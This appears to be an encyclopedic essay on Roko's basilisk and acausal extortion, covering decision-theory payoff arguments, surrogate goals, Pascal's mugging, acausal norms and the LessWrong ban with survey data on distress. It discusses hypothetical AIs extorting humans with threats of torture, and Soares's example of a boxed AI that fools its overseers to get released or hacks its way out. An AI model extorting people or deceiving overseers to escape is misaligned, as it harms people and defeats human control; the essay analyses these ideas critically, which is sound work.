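The randomness has to be real, or at least unpredictable to the blackmailer. If she could foresee the result of your coin toss, she would start the program only when you were going to pay.

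The policy helps least when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. A threatener that gains 100 from compliance and loses 5 by punishing will profit if more than about 4.8% of its targets comply. To keep the threat unprofitable, you would have to refuse more than 95% of the time, and a threatener that punished every refusal would then nearly always punish you. A powerful AI would probably lose little by punishing people, so giving in occasionally wouldn't protect you much from a threatener like Roko's.

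To calculate how often to give in, you also need to know what the threatener gains and loses. If you know nothing about this, the policy's supporters advise always refusing. They also advise holding firm to your idea of fairness, because if you become more generous each time a bargain fails, other people can profit by insisting on more. But if people's ideas of fairness are far apart and nobody adjusts, most of their bargains will fail.

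### Threats that do less damage

If agents can't be sure of preventing threats, they might still reduce the harm when someone carries one out. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on changes to how agents bargain that make everyone involved better off, whatever their original strategies were. Researchers call these changes safe Pareto improvements, after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

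The idea grew out of "surrogate goals". According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. An agent with a surrogate goal has deliberately come to care about something harmless, so that a threatener will target that instead of what the agent already cared about.

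Suppose a threatener would torture people unless an AI gave it resources. The AI's designers could make the AI care just as much about preventing anyone from creating a particular useless object. The threatener could then threaten to create the object instead. If the AI gives in to this threat as often as it would have to the threat of torture, the threatener gains as much as before. If the AI refuses, the threatener creates the object and nobody suffers.

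The AI has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it refused more often because the object was harmless, the threatener would go back to threatening torture. Making the object also must not take more resources than carrying out the torture would have. The threatener has to know about the surrogate goal and believe it is real. A human target would find it hard to give herself such a goal.

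This approach is attractive partly because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair or who is threatening whom. DiGiovanni thinks that safe Pareto improvements can reduce the harm from conflict without giving either side more bargaining power. He doesn't assume that agents will adopt them, because AIs or their overseers might first lock in commitments that rule these improvements out, or weaken the other side's incentive to agree.

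Finding these improvements can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study whether one exists in three kinds of setting where agents make commitments. They give efficient algorithms for some versions of the question and prove that others are computationally hard. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* that it held a workshop in February on how AI companies might make such improvements more likely, and that attendees stressed the need for more conceptual work.

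## What a person could know about a distant threatener

A policy of refusing protects a target if the threatener can predict that she will refuse. The threat works only if the target can also predict the threatener. Bob profits from a policy of punishing Alice because she has his complete source code and can see that he has that policy. Nobody alive has the source code of a future superintelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks this is a large part of why Roko's threat fails.

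### Real threats and bluffs

Yudkowsky made this objection on Reddit in 2014. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reproduces it in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a post for people frightened of the basilisk.

Yudkowsky starts with the objection to Roko's basilisk that most people think of first. According to LessWrong's entry on the basilisk, commenters said the AI would have no real reason to carry out its threat. Causal decision theory (CDT) makes this objection precise, but Yudkowsky rejects CDT, so he can't rely on it. He points out that most arguments for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also count against the objection.

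He therefore grants that choices can be linked without causation, and asks what the two parties would have to know. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Before you cooperate, you need to be able to tell a player who will cooperate if you do from one who only seems likely to. A blackmailer is similarly tempted to bluff, because its best outcome is for you to believe the threat and comply while it never uses resources to punish anyone.

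You can see the effect in Bob's payoffs. Alice's money is worth 100 to him, and punishing her would leave him 5 worse off:

| | Alice can read Bob's code | Alice guesses, and pays | Alice guesses, and refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob would punish refusal | 100 | 100 | −5 |
| Bob wouldn't punish refusal | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If Alice can read Bob's code, he gets 100 more by being willing to punish her for refusing to pay. If she is guessing, she makes the same guess whatever his policy is, so being willing to punish her gains him nothing if she pays and loses him 5 if she refuses. This is true even if Bob follows functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT), because her guess doesn't depend on his decision.

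The same comparison works for a threatener with many targets. The earlier inequality compared making a real threat with making no threat, and left out bluffing. Let p be the share of targets who comply if the threat is real, and b the share who comply if it is a bluff. The threatener's average gain per target is:

- Real threat: 100p − 5(1 − p)
- Bluff: 100b

A real threat is better for the threatener than a bluff if 100(p − b) > 5(1 − p), where p is the share of targets who comply with a real threat and b is the share who comply with a bluff. If half the targets comply with a real threat, the threatener gains 47.5 on average. If half would also comply with a bluff, it gains 50 by bluffing. With p at one half, following through is worthwhile only if it raises compliance by more than 2.5 percentage points over a bluff.

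Unlike a human bluffer, who has to put on a convincing act, a future AI wouldn't have to do anything, because the people who imagined it would have frightened themselves before it existed.

(A threatener with a grudge is an exception, since it wouldn't care whether anyone could tell in advance.)

### A guess is not a prediction

Raemon says that "vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count" as modelling it, even if someone has worried about the AI for weeks and feels she has a fairly good idea of how it would think. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain to make a specific, conditional deal with such a mind.

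A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* recommends a parallel argument by Nate Soares. Some people hope that an AI with goals unlike ours would still leave humanity a few stars if it followed a theory like FDT, because such agents cooperate with each other. Soares thinks this misunderstands why they cooperate. In his example, if someone sets out Newcomb's two boxes but decides whether to fill the opaque one without predicting which boxes a follower of FDT will take, she takes both. She also defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. She cooperates only when the other party's behaviour depends on hers in a way that gets her more of what she wants.

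Soares then imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The people who have it locked in a box offer to release it if it will later spend half the universe on things they value. They look over its code without fully understanding it and decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word. On average, they would get a quarter of the universe, which sounds better than what they expect from the next AI, so they let it out.

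But an AI that planned to cheat them would have looked the same and got the same 50%. It would have got out too, and would have kept the whole universe. The AI therefore has no reason to keep its word. The deal works only if the people's decision to release it depends on what it will really do, and theirs depends on a guess. (Soares thinks that in practice it would simply hack its way out.)

Suppose you help a future AI because you think there is a 50% chance that it will punish people who refuse. Your estimate comes from your ideas about AIs in general, so it would be the same even if this particular AI were never going to punish anyone. The AI can therefore get your help without carrying out the threat.

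Understanding most of the AI's mind might not be enough either. Soares imagines that it hides a password in a part of its mind too complicated for humans to understand. Another superintelligence could find the password, and the AI cooperates only with those who can. A threatener could likewise punish targets for refusing only if they were able to find the password, and bluff everyone else.

A threat is even harder to make work than the deal in Soares's story. There, the people want to be able to read the AI's mind, and an AI that could gain from the deal has some reason to help them, though it has a stronger reason to fool them. The target of a threat doesn't want to be able to tell whether it is real, since that would only make her worth threatening. And Roko's AI can't make its mind easier for her to read while she is deciding, because it doesn't exist yet.

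### Whether a rough picture could be enough

In Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip, so perhaps a target doesn't need to know much about a threatener either.

A LessWrong user who defended the basilisk at length in April 2026 argued that nearly everything in a superintelligence's mind is irrelevant to whether it will torture someone. In the user's view, the decision depends on a short argument that punishing people benefits the AI if they can foresee it, and a human can follow this argument as well as an AI can. The same user had pointed out elsewhere that Yudkowsky once recommended cooperating with a paperclip maximiser in another universe, even though nobody could know such a maximiser in much detail.

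A person can predict what the AI will do from a short argument for punishing people only if the AI's reasoning stops there. The AI could go on to an equally short argument that it needn't bother, because people can't tell whether it will really punish them. The defender considers a similar case, in which the AI works through the argument for torture in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. The defender answers that under a theory like FDT, an argument the AI can discard in this way was never sound, so the human was mistaken to accept it. But Yudkowsky's objection implies the same thing, that the frightened person may have followed the first argument perfectly and still be wrong about the AI.

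Whoever writes a thought experiment about a paperclip maximiser in another universe can stipulate that each side knows how the other reasons, but nobody can stipulate this about a real AI.

Other people have looked for a threatener with a simpler mind. One LessWrong user described an alien who controls an obedient superintelligence. The alien uses it to simulate other civilisations, watches you realise that such an alien might exist, and resolves to torture copies of you unless you do X. You would need to predict only the alien, and its mind might be no more complicated than yours.

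Another user answered that we know nothing about aliens and often can't predict other humans. The person who had raised the scenario mostly agreed, adding that you would have to work out what the alien was seeing as well as what it was thinking. Someone else asked what the alien wanted. The reply was that it could want anything, including that you order chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, if this would eventually lead us to build an AI slightly more to its liking. The commenter who had asked objected that the alien can't make you do what it wants if you don't know what that is. The same commenter then posted a message in capital letters, supposedly from the aliens, ordering the worried user to persuade a cryptocurrency billionaire to sponsor effective altruism. The worried user took this as ridicule.

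A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that the AI doesn't need you to be certain. It might reason that torture makes people slightly more likely to cooperate. If their cooperation makes the AI more likely to exist, even a slight increase could be worth the resources torture requires.

High stakes do make a difference. If half the targets comply with a real threat, following through is worthwhile when it raises compliance, compared with bluffing, by more than:

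| Gain from each person who complies | Share of refusers punished | Required rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 2.5 percentage points |
| 100 | 11% | 0.275 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | All | 0.00025 percentage points |

So if the AI has a great deal to gain, a very weak link would be enough, but there has to be one. The commenter compares a world where people fear torture with one where they don't. The AI has to compare two worlds where people fear torture equally, but it happens in only one of them. If their fear comes entirely from their own imaginations, the same number of people comply in both worlds, so it makes no difference how much the AI has to gain.

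It is hard to be sure the link is exactly zero. If people and AIs reason in somewhat similar ways, your conclusion that an AI would punish you might be faint evidence that it will. But another commenter on Raemon's post points out that understanding a decision theory, even very deeply, is different from having a mind that implements it. Reading about FDT doesn't make your brain run the same procedure as an AI that follows it.

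According to a LessWrong comment, someone asked Soares whether he thought an AI could reduce the probability that it would carry out such a punishment to below something like 1 in 10²⁴. He answered, "Flatly: yes." That is a remarkably confident claim about a mind that people supposedly can't model, although you can be fairly sure you haven't read a document even if you don't know what is in it.

The target in the earlier example needs far less confidence than that. At a 50% chance of follow-through, refusing had an expected loss of 500, compared with a loss of 100 for complying. If she lowers her estimate of that chance below 10%, the expected loss from refusing falls below 100, and she should refuse. The bluffing objection could easily be enough to lower it that far. If the punishment were a thousand times worse, though, her estimate would have to be below 0.01%.

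### AIs that can read each other

Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory in a 2009 post, agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work. But in a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, he says he is "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI, because the argument about human ignorance will no longer apply. His worry holds whether or not we would approve of the AI's goals.

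Two advanced AIs might know enough about each other to tell a real policy from a bluff. That would put them in the first column of Bob's table, where a willingness to punish is worth 100. Yudkowsky suggested something similar about trade in a 2014 comment: two AIs with very good knowledge of each other, both strongly motivated to cooperate, might be able to do so with confidence. The same knowledge would let one of them make a believable threat.

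Acausal blackmail could matter to people even if nobody can threaten them directly. Suppose we build an AI that cares about human beings, and a distant AI threatens to create and torture creatures like us unless ours does what it wants. Our AI might give up resources it would have spent on us, or refuse and let the torture happen. Its designers might prefer it not to learn enough about distant minds to become a target, but it would need much the same knowledge to trade with those minds. A firm policy of refusing threats could also protect our AI, if it committed to that policy before the distant AI made its own commitment.

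Dai thinks that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that we probably won't solve soon without help from a superintelligence. So the bluffing objection gives a person today a good reason not to comply, but it doesn't settle how an AI should deal with threats from other AIs.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Even if you were sure that some future AI would punish people for refusing, you would still have to know which AI it was and what it wanted.

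A similar difficulty affects Pascal's wager, in which the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that you should live as a believer in God because you gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose only a little if not. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, then outweighs the loss. The usual reply is that Pascal considered only one god. Another god might give the same reward to people who believe something else, or might punish anyone who believes for the sake of a reward.

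Roko's threat resembles Pascal's wager, except that it involves a punishment for refusing instead of a reward for believing. Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* takes its title from this resemblance. But the punishment doesn't have to be infinite, so the threat is closer to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009.

In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal doubts it. The mugger replies that if there is even one chance in 1,000 that he will keep his word, Pascal should accept an offer of 2,000 times the wallet's value, since he would get back twice its value on average. Pascal says that such a large payment is even less likely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. He gets the wallet by promising 1,000 quadrillion happy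 days of life. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger wants five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits.

Handing over the wallet seems absurd, partly because the mugger could come back tomorrow and do it again. Yet the case for handing it over looks like an ordinary expected-utility calculation.

### Rival threateners

You can reply to Roko's threat as you can to the wager, by looking for agents with the opposite demand. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined two AIs that hate each other and both want to come into existence, so that the second will torture you for helping the first. Another user claimed to have precommitted to siding against anyone who threatens torture and anyone who gives in to them. A superintelligence with that policy would also be a rival threatener.

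Now add to the target's earlier calculation a rival that would punish her just as severely for complying. She gives it a probability of 0.0009 of existing and, again, an even chance of following through:

- Refusing: 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500
- Complying: 100 + 0.0009 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 550

Complying now cuts her expected loss from punishment by only 50 (500 − 450), which is less than the 100 she would lose by complying. She should refuse as long as the rival's probability of existing is above 0.0008, even if the rival is less likely to exist than the original threatener.

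This didn't comfort the user with the alien scenario, because it seems to mean that somebody will torture you whatever you do. A rival threatener doesn't make the target any safer, but complying doesn't either, and her question was whether to comply. If enough targets notice this, few will comply with any threatener, and threatening them won't be worthwhile.

A better reply is that the possibilities aren't symmetric. The basilisk's defender argued that an AI would probably want to exist, whereas there is no comparable reason to expect an AI that punishes people for helping. The AI would also originate on our planet, perhaps within decades, which makes it much less arbitrary than one of Pascal's possible gods. (Somebody objected that a thing that doesn't exist can't want anything. This doesn't help, because the threat depends on what the AI will want once it exists.)

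The defender is probably right that the probabilities don't cancel exactly. However, an AI that wants itself to exist may be unhappy if you help to build a different one. Suppose that ten different projects might each produce an AI with a probability of 0.0001, and that each AI would punish people who hadn't helped its own project. Helping one project reduces your expected loss by 0.0001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 50, which again isn't worth 100. The total probability of a threatener is still one in a thousand, but you can satisfy only one of the ten possible AIs.

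The ten AIs might settle on a common demand, since the defender thinks that agents clever enough to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate. You would then have to know what that demand was, and people who take the basilisk seriously disagree about it. Roko's AI wanted people to give their money to reducing existential risk, while the later version wants them to speed up AI development. Someone who campaigns to slow AI down for safety might meet the first demand but violate the second.

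Another commenter noticed that the popular version of the worry is a prisoner's dilemma among the people who might build the AI, in which each person helps because others may help and the AI will punish those who didn't. But this assumes that the builders are working specifically towards an AI that extorts people, and they would first have to agree on that strange and unpleasant goal. The defender replied that the worry was about an AI that takes up extortion without anyone having planned it. That is more plausible, but it makes it harder to know what the AI will demand.

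### When the punishment is enormous

Rival threateners give the target a reason to refuse only while the punishment is fairly small. In the example, she has a 0.0005 chance of punishment from the first AI if she refuses and a 0.00045 chance from the rival if she complies, so complying lowers her chance of punishment by 0.00005. If the punishment is a loss of 1,000,000, complying reduces her expected loss by only 50 and she should refuse, but if it is a loss of 10,000,000, the reduction is 500 and she should comply.

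Assuming a more likely rival only delays the problem, because a large enough loss still outweighs any remaining difference in probability. If the rival is 99.99% as likely as the original threatener, the difference is 0.00000005, and a loss of ten billion again makes complying worth 500. The basilisk's defender relies on losses this large when claiming that, by your own values, nothing could matter more than avoiding sufficiently painful torture.

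But if the rival is very slightly more likely than the original, the same calculation gives the target an equally strong reason to refuse. With a large enough punishment, her decision depends entirely on which of two almost equal guesses is larger, and she has no way to find out, because nobody can estimate the goals of unknown minds to eight decimal places.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to avoid this, mostly with Pascal's mugging in mind. One is to limit how much any outcome can count, whether good or bad. If the worst possible outcome counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the target never gets beyond 50 and keeps refusing. But any particular limit is hard to justify, and someone imagining extreme torture may not accept that twice as much is hardly worse.

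Another response is that more extraordinary claims are less probable. If a punishment ten times as bad is at least ten times less likely, making it worse doesn't raise the expected loss. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this for claims that you are in a unique position to affect an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky noted that it could force you to reject such a claim even when the evidence for it is overwhelming. Hanson's version is also less helpful to someone who fears a very long punishment for herself alone.

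In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a mugger standing in front of Pascal names a figure, but someone who imagines a threatening AI has to supply the figure herself. Nobody has told her that the punishment would last a thousand years, and she could as easily have imagined a million. A threatener can also bluff about a terrible punishment as easily as a mild one, so the size of an imagined punishment is no evidence that it will happen. If targets always give in once a threat is bad enough, threateners have a reason to make their threats worse, which is one reason to have a policy of refusing.

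None of this completely solves Pascal's mugging, but that puzzle also arises outside acausal blackmail. Someone who thinks she must obey the basilisk because of a tiny chance of enormous suffering should also obey a stranger who makes the same threat and claims to have magic powers, yet almost nobody thinks we should obey the stranger.

### Many parties instead of one

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that a civilisation reasoning about distant minds would do better to ask what a very large number of them would agree on than to concentrate on a single threatener. He believes that acausal trade poses no powerful information hazards once one reasons about it carefully.

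Critch expects distant agents to reason about each other through arguments and proofs, as FairBot does, because nested simulations take so much computation. He also thinks trading with one partner at a time is inefficient, since something that many civilisations value would bring rewards from all of them at once. Civilisations could also agree on norms as easily as on trades, and refuse to deal with anyone who broke them.

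It may seem that each civilisation would have to wait for the others before adopting a norm. Critch points to a result called Payor's Lemma, which avoids this in six steps. Let x be the claim that all the members of some group uphold a norm, and let T be the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". Suppose we can prove that the members will all uphold the norm if T is provable. Then:

1. If x is true, T is true.
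2. So if x is provable, T is provable.
3. If T is provable, x is true, by the supposition.
4. So if x is provable, x is true, which is T itself.
5. We have now proved T, so T is provable.
6. So x is true, by the supposition again.

Nobody has to go first. But the lemma applies to any norm that meets the condition, including a nasty one, so Critch needs a separate argument about which norms to expect.

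His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. "You should get my consent before entering my home" seems more important than a norm about keeping up with fashion, and he thinks this is because it protects a boundary. On a larger scale, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Torturing copies of people to control what the originals do would presumably break such a norm.

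Yudkowsky has argued for something similar. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, describes the basilisk as a "utility function inverter", an agent that puts pressure on others by threatening to bring about what they least want. Yudkowsky thinks that rational agents should strongly oppose such agents, because nobody wants to live in a reality where people routinely negotiate like that. (He was writing about commitment races, not about the basilisk.)

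Opposition from other agents could make a threat unprofitable even if it works on its targets. If half the targets comply, the threatener gains an average of 47.5 from each. Suppose other agents would have done the threatener favours worth 1,000 per target, but won't deal with extorters. If there is more than a 4.75% chance that they will find out about the threats or correctly predict them, the threatener should leave its targets alone.

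Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own laws and relationships. In this analogy, an adult who tried to extort the child would have to worry about what the other adults thought.

### Doubts about the norms

There is little evidence for this picture, comforting as it may be. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, and says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety. One reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agrees that distant agents would mostly use abstract reasoning and that thinking about all of them together is useful, but doubts much of the rest. Critch has produced little convincing mathematics about boundaries. Searching for proofs is intractable in practice, and nobody knows how to extend results like FairBot's far beyond simple games. Our moral philosophy may also reflect the peculiarities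 of life on Earth. Most civilisations might hate something we don't, such as logarithmic spirals, for reasons we can't guess.

The norms also might not protect us. We have very little to offer a powerful AI, so it might not count us among the parties whose agreement matters. The reviewer suggests that our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors whom others can mistreat in turn. Humans leave animals out of their bargains because animals can't argue their case, and the basilisk's defender worries that superintelligences might leave humans out for the same reason.

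One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asks why distant civilisations would develop norms when they could combine all their goals into a single utility function and maximise that. Critch replies that combining goals already requires norms, because the parties have to decide how much weight each gets, and some might exaggerate their preferences to get more. The same commenter thinks many of the parties may be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, which would make their norms even harder to predict. Another commenter points out that coercion is obviously effective and stable on Earth, whatever rational agents ought to think of it.

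Critch's argument seems to weaken Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky says you can't know enough about a superintelligence for its threat to be real, but Critch says you can work out a good deal about distant minds by fairly simple reasoning. One anxious reader found Critch's claim scarier than the story about simulations. The basilisk's defender argues that if simple reasoning is enough to work out norms, it is also enough to work out threats.

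The two positions are compatible, though. You can often predict what a large group will do without being able to predict what any one member will do, as with a traffic jam. A norm depends on what most agents would accept, while a threat depends on whether one particular agent will carry out a punishment that gains it nothing once the target has refused. Critch's kind of reasoning would support a threat only if you thought most distant agents favour punishing people who don't help them. But someone who can't work out what most of them favour can't rely on their norms for protection either.

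Critch developed the idea further in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He starts with the kind of problem Schelling made famous. Suppose you have to meet someone in Paris tomorrow during the day, but you haven't agreed where or when, and the phones are down. You would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten more people had to find the same place, you would be more confident, because everyone would be looking for the most obvious answer and would know that the others were too.

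Critch then asks what members of a vast range of civilisations would answer if each had to call something good or bad while trying to give the most common answer. He thinks they would converge on some simple judgements, especially about behaviour that helps or harms a civilisation as it grows. He says this wouldn't show that anything is good. It also wouldn't show that they would act on those judgements, since an AI could correctly guess that "extortion is bad" was the most common answer and still extort people.

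A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* thinks that the answers depend on how you divide up the questions. A civilisation that steals from outsiders might agree that "stealing is bad" is the most common answer, but find the question unnatural. If you asked it separately about stealing from one's own group and from outsiders, it might expect everyone to agree that the first is bad and the second is good. Powerful AIs could likewise distinguish between threatening their own group and threatening outsiders, who might well include humans.

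## Harm from believing the argument and from suppressing it

Whether or not Roko's argument is sound, it has badly frightened some people, and LessWrong's attempt to protect its readers by hiding it made it famous. Both are real harms. As far as anyone knows, no AI has punished a person for ignoring the threat that the argument describes.

### The deletion and the ban

The first reported harm predates Roko's post of July 2010. In the post, as quoted in LessWrong's entry, he mentioned that somebody at the Singularity Institute had worried about this kind of punishment "to the point of having terrible nightmares". According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people at the institute, where Roko was an intern, were already discussing something like the basilisk.

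In an angry reply, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for removing the post. It might give readers nightmares, and it might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. Within four hours he had deleted the post and all the comments. In the notice he put up in their place, he relied on the first reason, claiming that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this justified removing it even if everything in it was false. He also banned further discussion of the subject.

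A website can remove a post for upsetting people without taking a position on decision theory. But outsiders mostly noticed Yudkowsky's other reason for removing the post, which sounded as if he thought the threat was real.

Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. When he came back briefly a few months later, he said he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". He seems to have estimated a roughly 1 in 500 chance that thinking about them had seriously harmed him, so he treated the danger as a real possibility.

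Moderators went on deleting comments about the basilisk, and people who wanted to discuss it wrote in hints. One user protested with a threat. Whenever they saw the site censor a post, they would email right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed, and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. People on LessWrong took this seriously, but Yudkowsky didn't give in. (This was an ordinary threat, from someone who existed and could carry it out, and he treated it as he had told everyone to treat the acausal kind.)

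About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky joined a discussion of the basilisk in an uncensored Reddit thread. LessWrong lifted its ban on the topic in October 2015 and published an encyclopedia entry about it. Bensinger reported both changes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* and added that moderators might still delete particularly poor discussions.

### How the ban made the idea famous

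A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. But according to LessWrong's entry, most of the people who replied to Roko had rejected his argument. Yudkowsky had deleted their objections along with the post, and the ban stopped them from repeating those objections on the site.

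RationalWiki's article describes the replies a little differently, with commenters complaining that just reading Roko's words had made them more likely to be punished. Both accounts may be accurate, since RationalWiki also says the deleted thread contained extensive refutations, but each site has an interest in how the story is told.

RationalWiki's passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source of information about the episode for several years. RationalWiki created the article partly because frightened LessWrong readers, who couldn't discuss the basilisk there, had started emailing its editors for help. The editor who began the article later said that these emails had since stopped. The article may have reassured people, or they may just have read it instead of writing in.

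The ban therefore did the most harm to the people it was meant to protect. It might have kept some people from hearing of the basilisk, but it hid the best counterarguments from those who already knew about it.

In July 2014, *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" and wrote that at least some of them believed everything the basilisk required. According to LessWrong's entry, neither he nor the others who made this claim offered any evidence apart from the moderation. The ban on discussion had made evidence hard to collect. A few people did take the idea seriously. RationalWiki quotes Michael Anissimov, who had been the institute's advocacy director, calling people foolish in 2013 for not taking the basilisk seriously.

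The webcomic *xkcd* also mentioned the basilisk in 2014. Later, a character in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* decided to work on an AI because its successors might punish anyone who hadn't helped. This reasoning follows the popular misreading of Roko, who didn't want anyone to build such an AI.

The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* shows how far the idea had spread among people who read LessWrong or had moved on to related sites. About 73% of those who answered knew what the basilisk was. When asked where they had read the argument, only a fifth, 323 people, named Roko's post, and some of them had presumably read a copy, since the post was up for just a few hours. RationalWiki was named by 314 people, and hundreds more had come across the argument on Reddit or by word of mouth.

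Yudkowsky has since written that he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and called removing the post "a huge mistake". He still believes that people shouldn't spread ideas like this, but he regrets shouting and not making it clear that he thought Roko was wrong. Bensinger thinks the strategy was bad whatever Yudkowsky believed. If Yudkowsky thought someone might repair the argument, he shouldn't have drawn attention to it by telling Roko off in public. If he didn't, years of banning the topic were a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

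LessWrong's entry contrasts the ban with Bostrom's remark that the best response to an information hazard is often no response. According to RationalWiki, people often posted strange extrapolations of the site's ideas, and nearly all of these got a few downvotes and dropped out of view. Roko's post might well have gone the same way. But it would have stayed where anyone prone to nightmares could find it, so ignoring it would also have done harm, though probably much less than the ban did.

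Deleting the post quietly was another option. Commenters on Bensinger's post argued about the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. One pointed out that people only hear about censorship that fails. On Reddit, whose code LessWrong used at the time, moderators could remove a comment without its writer noticing, and a bot on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter doubted that this would fool active users for long. The basilisk is weak evidence about more discreet methods, because it is a single, unusual case in which the site's founder shouted in capital letters and then deleted something many people had already read.

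The ridicule may also have hurt research. One respondent to the 2016 survey complained that people focused so much on how silly the basilisk was that most never considered more plausible ideas about acausal trade.

### How many people it has frightened

In 2023, more than ten years after Roko's post, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that a new user worried about the basilisk or something similar turned up "once a month or so". RationalWiki's editors describe people who were severely distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly, and forum users who tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them.

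Reports like these show that the distress is real, but not how common it is. People who hear about the basilisk and aren't bothered don't write to moderators. Some of the most frightened presumably don't either, because they may think that mentioning it would make things worse. The reports also don't separate people whom the argument made anxious from people who were already anxious and found something new to worry about.

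There doesn't seem to be any clinical study of this. The nearest thing to a count is the 2016 survey, which asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about the basilisk:

| Longest time spent worrying | Number of people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| An hour or less | 711 | 46.8% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

For most people, then, the worry passed quickly. But 13 people had worried for at least a month, and four of them for years.

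These figures come from volunteers, who probably didn't include anyone whose fear had driven them away from such websites. The wording of the questions also mattered. Asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, only 331 people said yes, including 189 who said they worry about everything. Yet in the table, 804 people reported spending some time worrying. Perhaps many of them counted a minute's thought about the problem as worry.

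The survey's organiser also asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Of 1,469 people, 75 (about 5%) said yes, and another 339 said yes but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. The organiser had expected fewer. Eight of the people who called the argument correct had said elsewhere that they didn't know what it was, and a few percent of people in any survey will agree to almost anything. So Auerbach was right that some people in these circles accepted the argument, but it was never the general view.

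Auerbach also quoted a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic people were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about it, but the difference was much bigger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. This fits the suspicion that the basilisk often becomes a focus for anxiety people already have, but doesn't prove it, because people with these conditions may also be more easily frightened by a new idea.

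Critics have accused the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of profiting from fear of the basilisk. In a survey, people who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute. However, the most common donation among them was ten dollars, whereas the AI in the argument demands all of a person's disposable income. The survey's organiser argues that anybody capable of worrying about the basilisk probably worries about AI in general, and so is more likely to donate anyway. The survey can't be used to test this explanation, because someone who fears the basilisk will also say they fear AI.

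### Advice to frightened readers

Raemon has seen the same exchange many times. A worried user describes their fear, someone explains why the threat doesn't work, and the user comes back with a special case the explanation didn't cover. It seems to Raemon that no explanation is ever enough, because these people are in a loop of anxiety that further analysis prolongs. Raemon therefore advises them to find something else interesting to think about, get some sleep and exercise, and see friends.

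Raemon suggests that people whose friends have been dismissive ask one of them to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. A friend may agree to that more readily than to an open-ended commitment. Raemon also recommends therapy, and guesses that over 30% of people whose fear has lasted more than a month have symptoms of depression or anxiety that need medical attention. A commenter added that a therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to help someone with anxiety about it.

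There is little evidence for any of this, as Raemon acknowledges. Raemon had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and asked readers who had done so to explain how. RationalWiki's editors say that other people have worked through the fear and calmed down. Moderators may not hear from people once they feel better.

Raemon also argues that people should stop thinking about acausal trade, because thinking about it is dangerous if it is risky, and worrying about it is mostly a waste of time if it isn't. This leaves out the possibility that frightened people care about most, that the threat is real and they could do something to protect themselves. Raemon lists that possibility earlier in the same post. Ruling it out requires an argument that such threats don't work on humans, and Raemon relies on Yudkowsky's point that nobody knows enough about a future AI to tell a real threat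 from a bluff.

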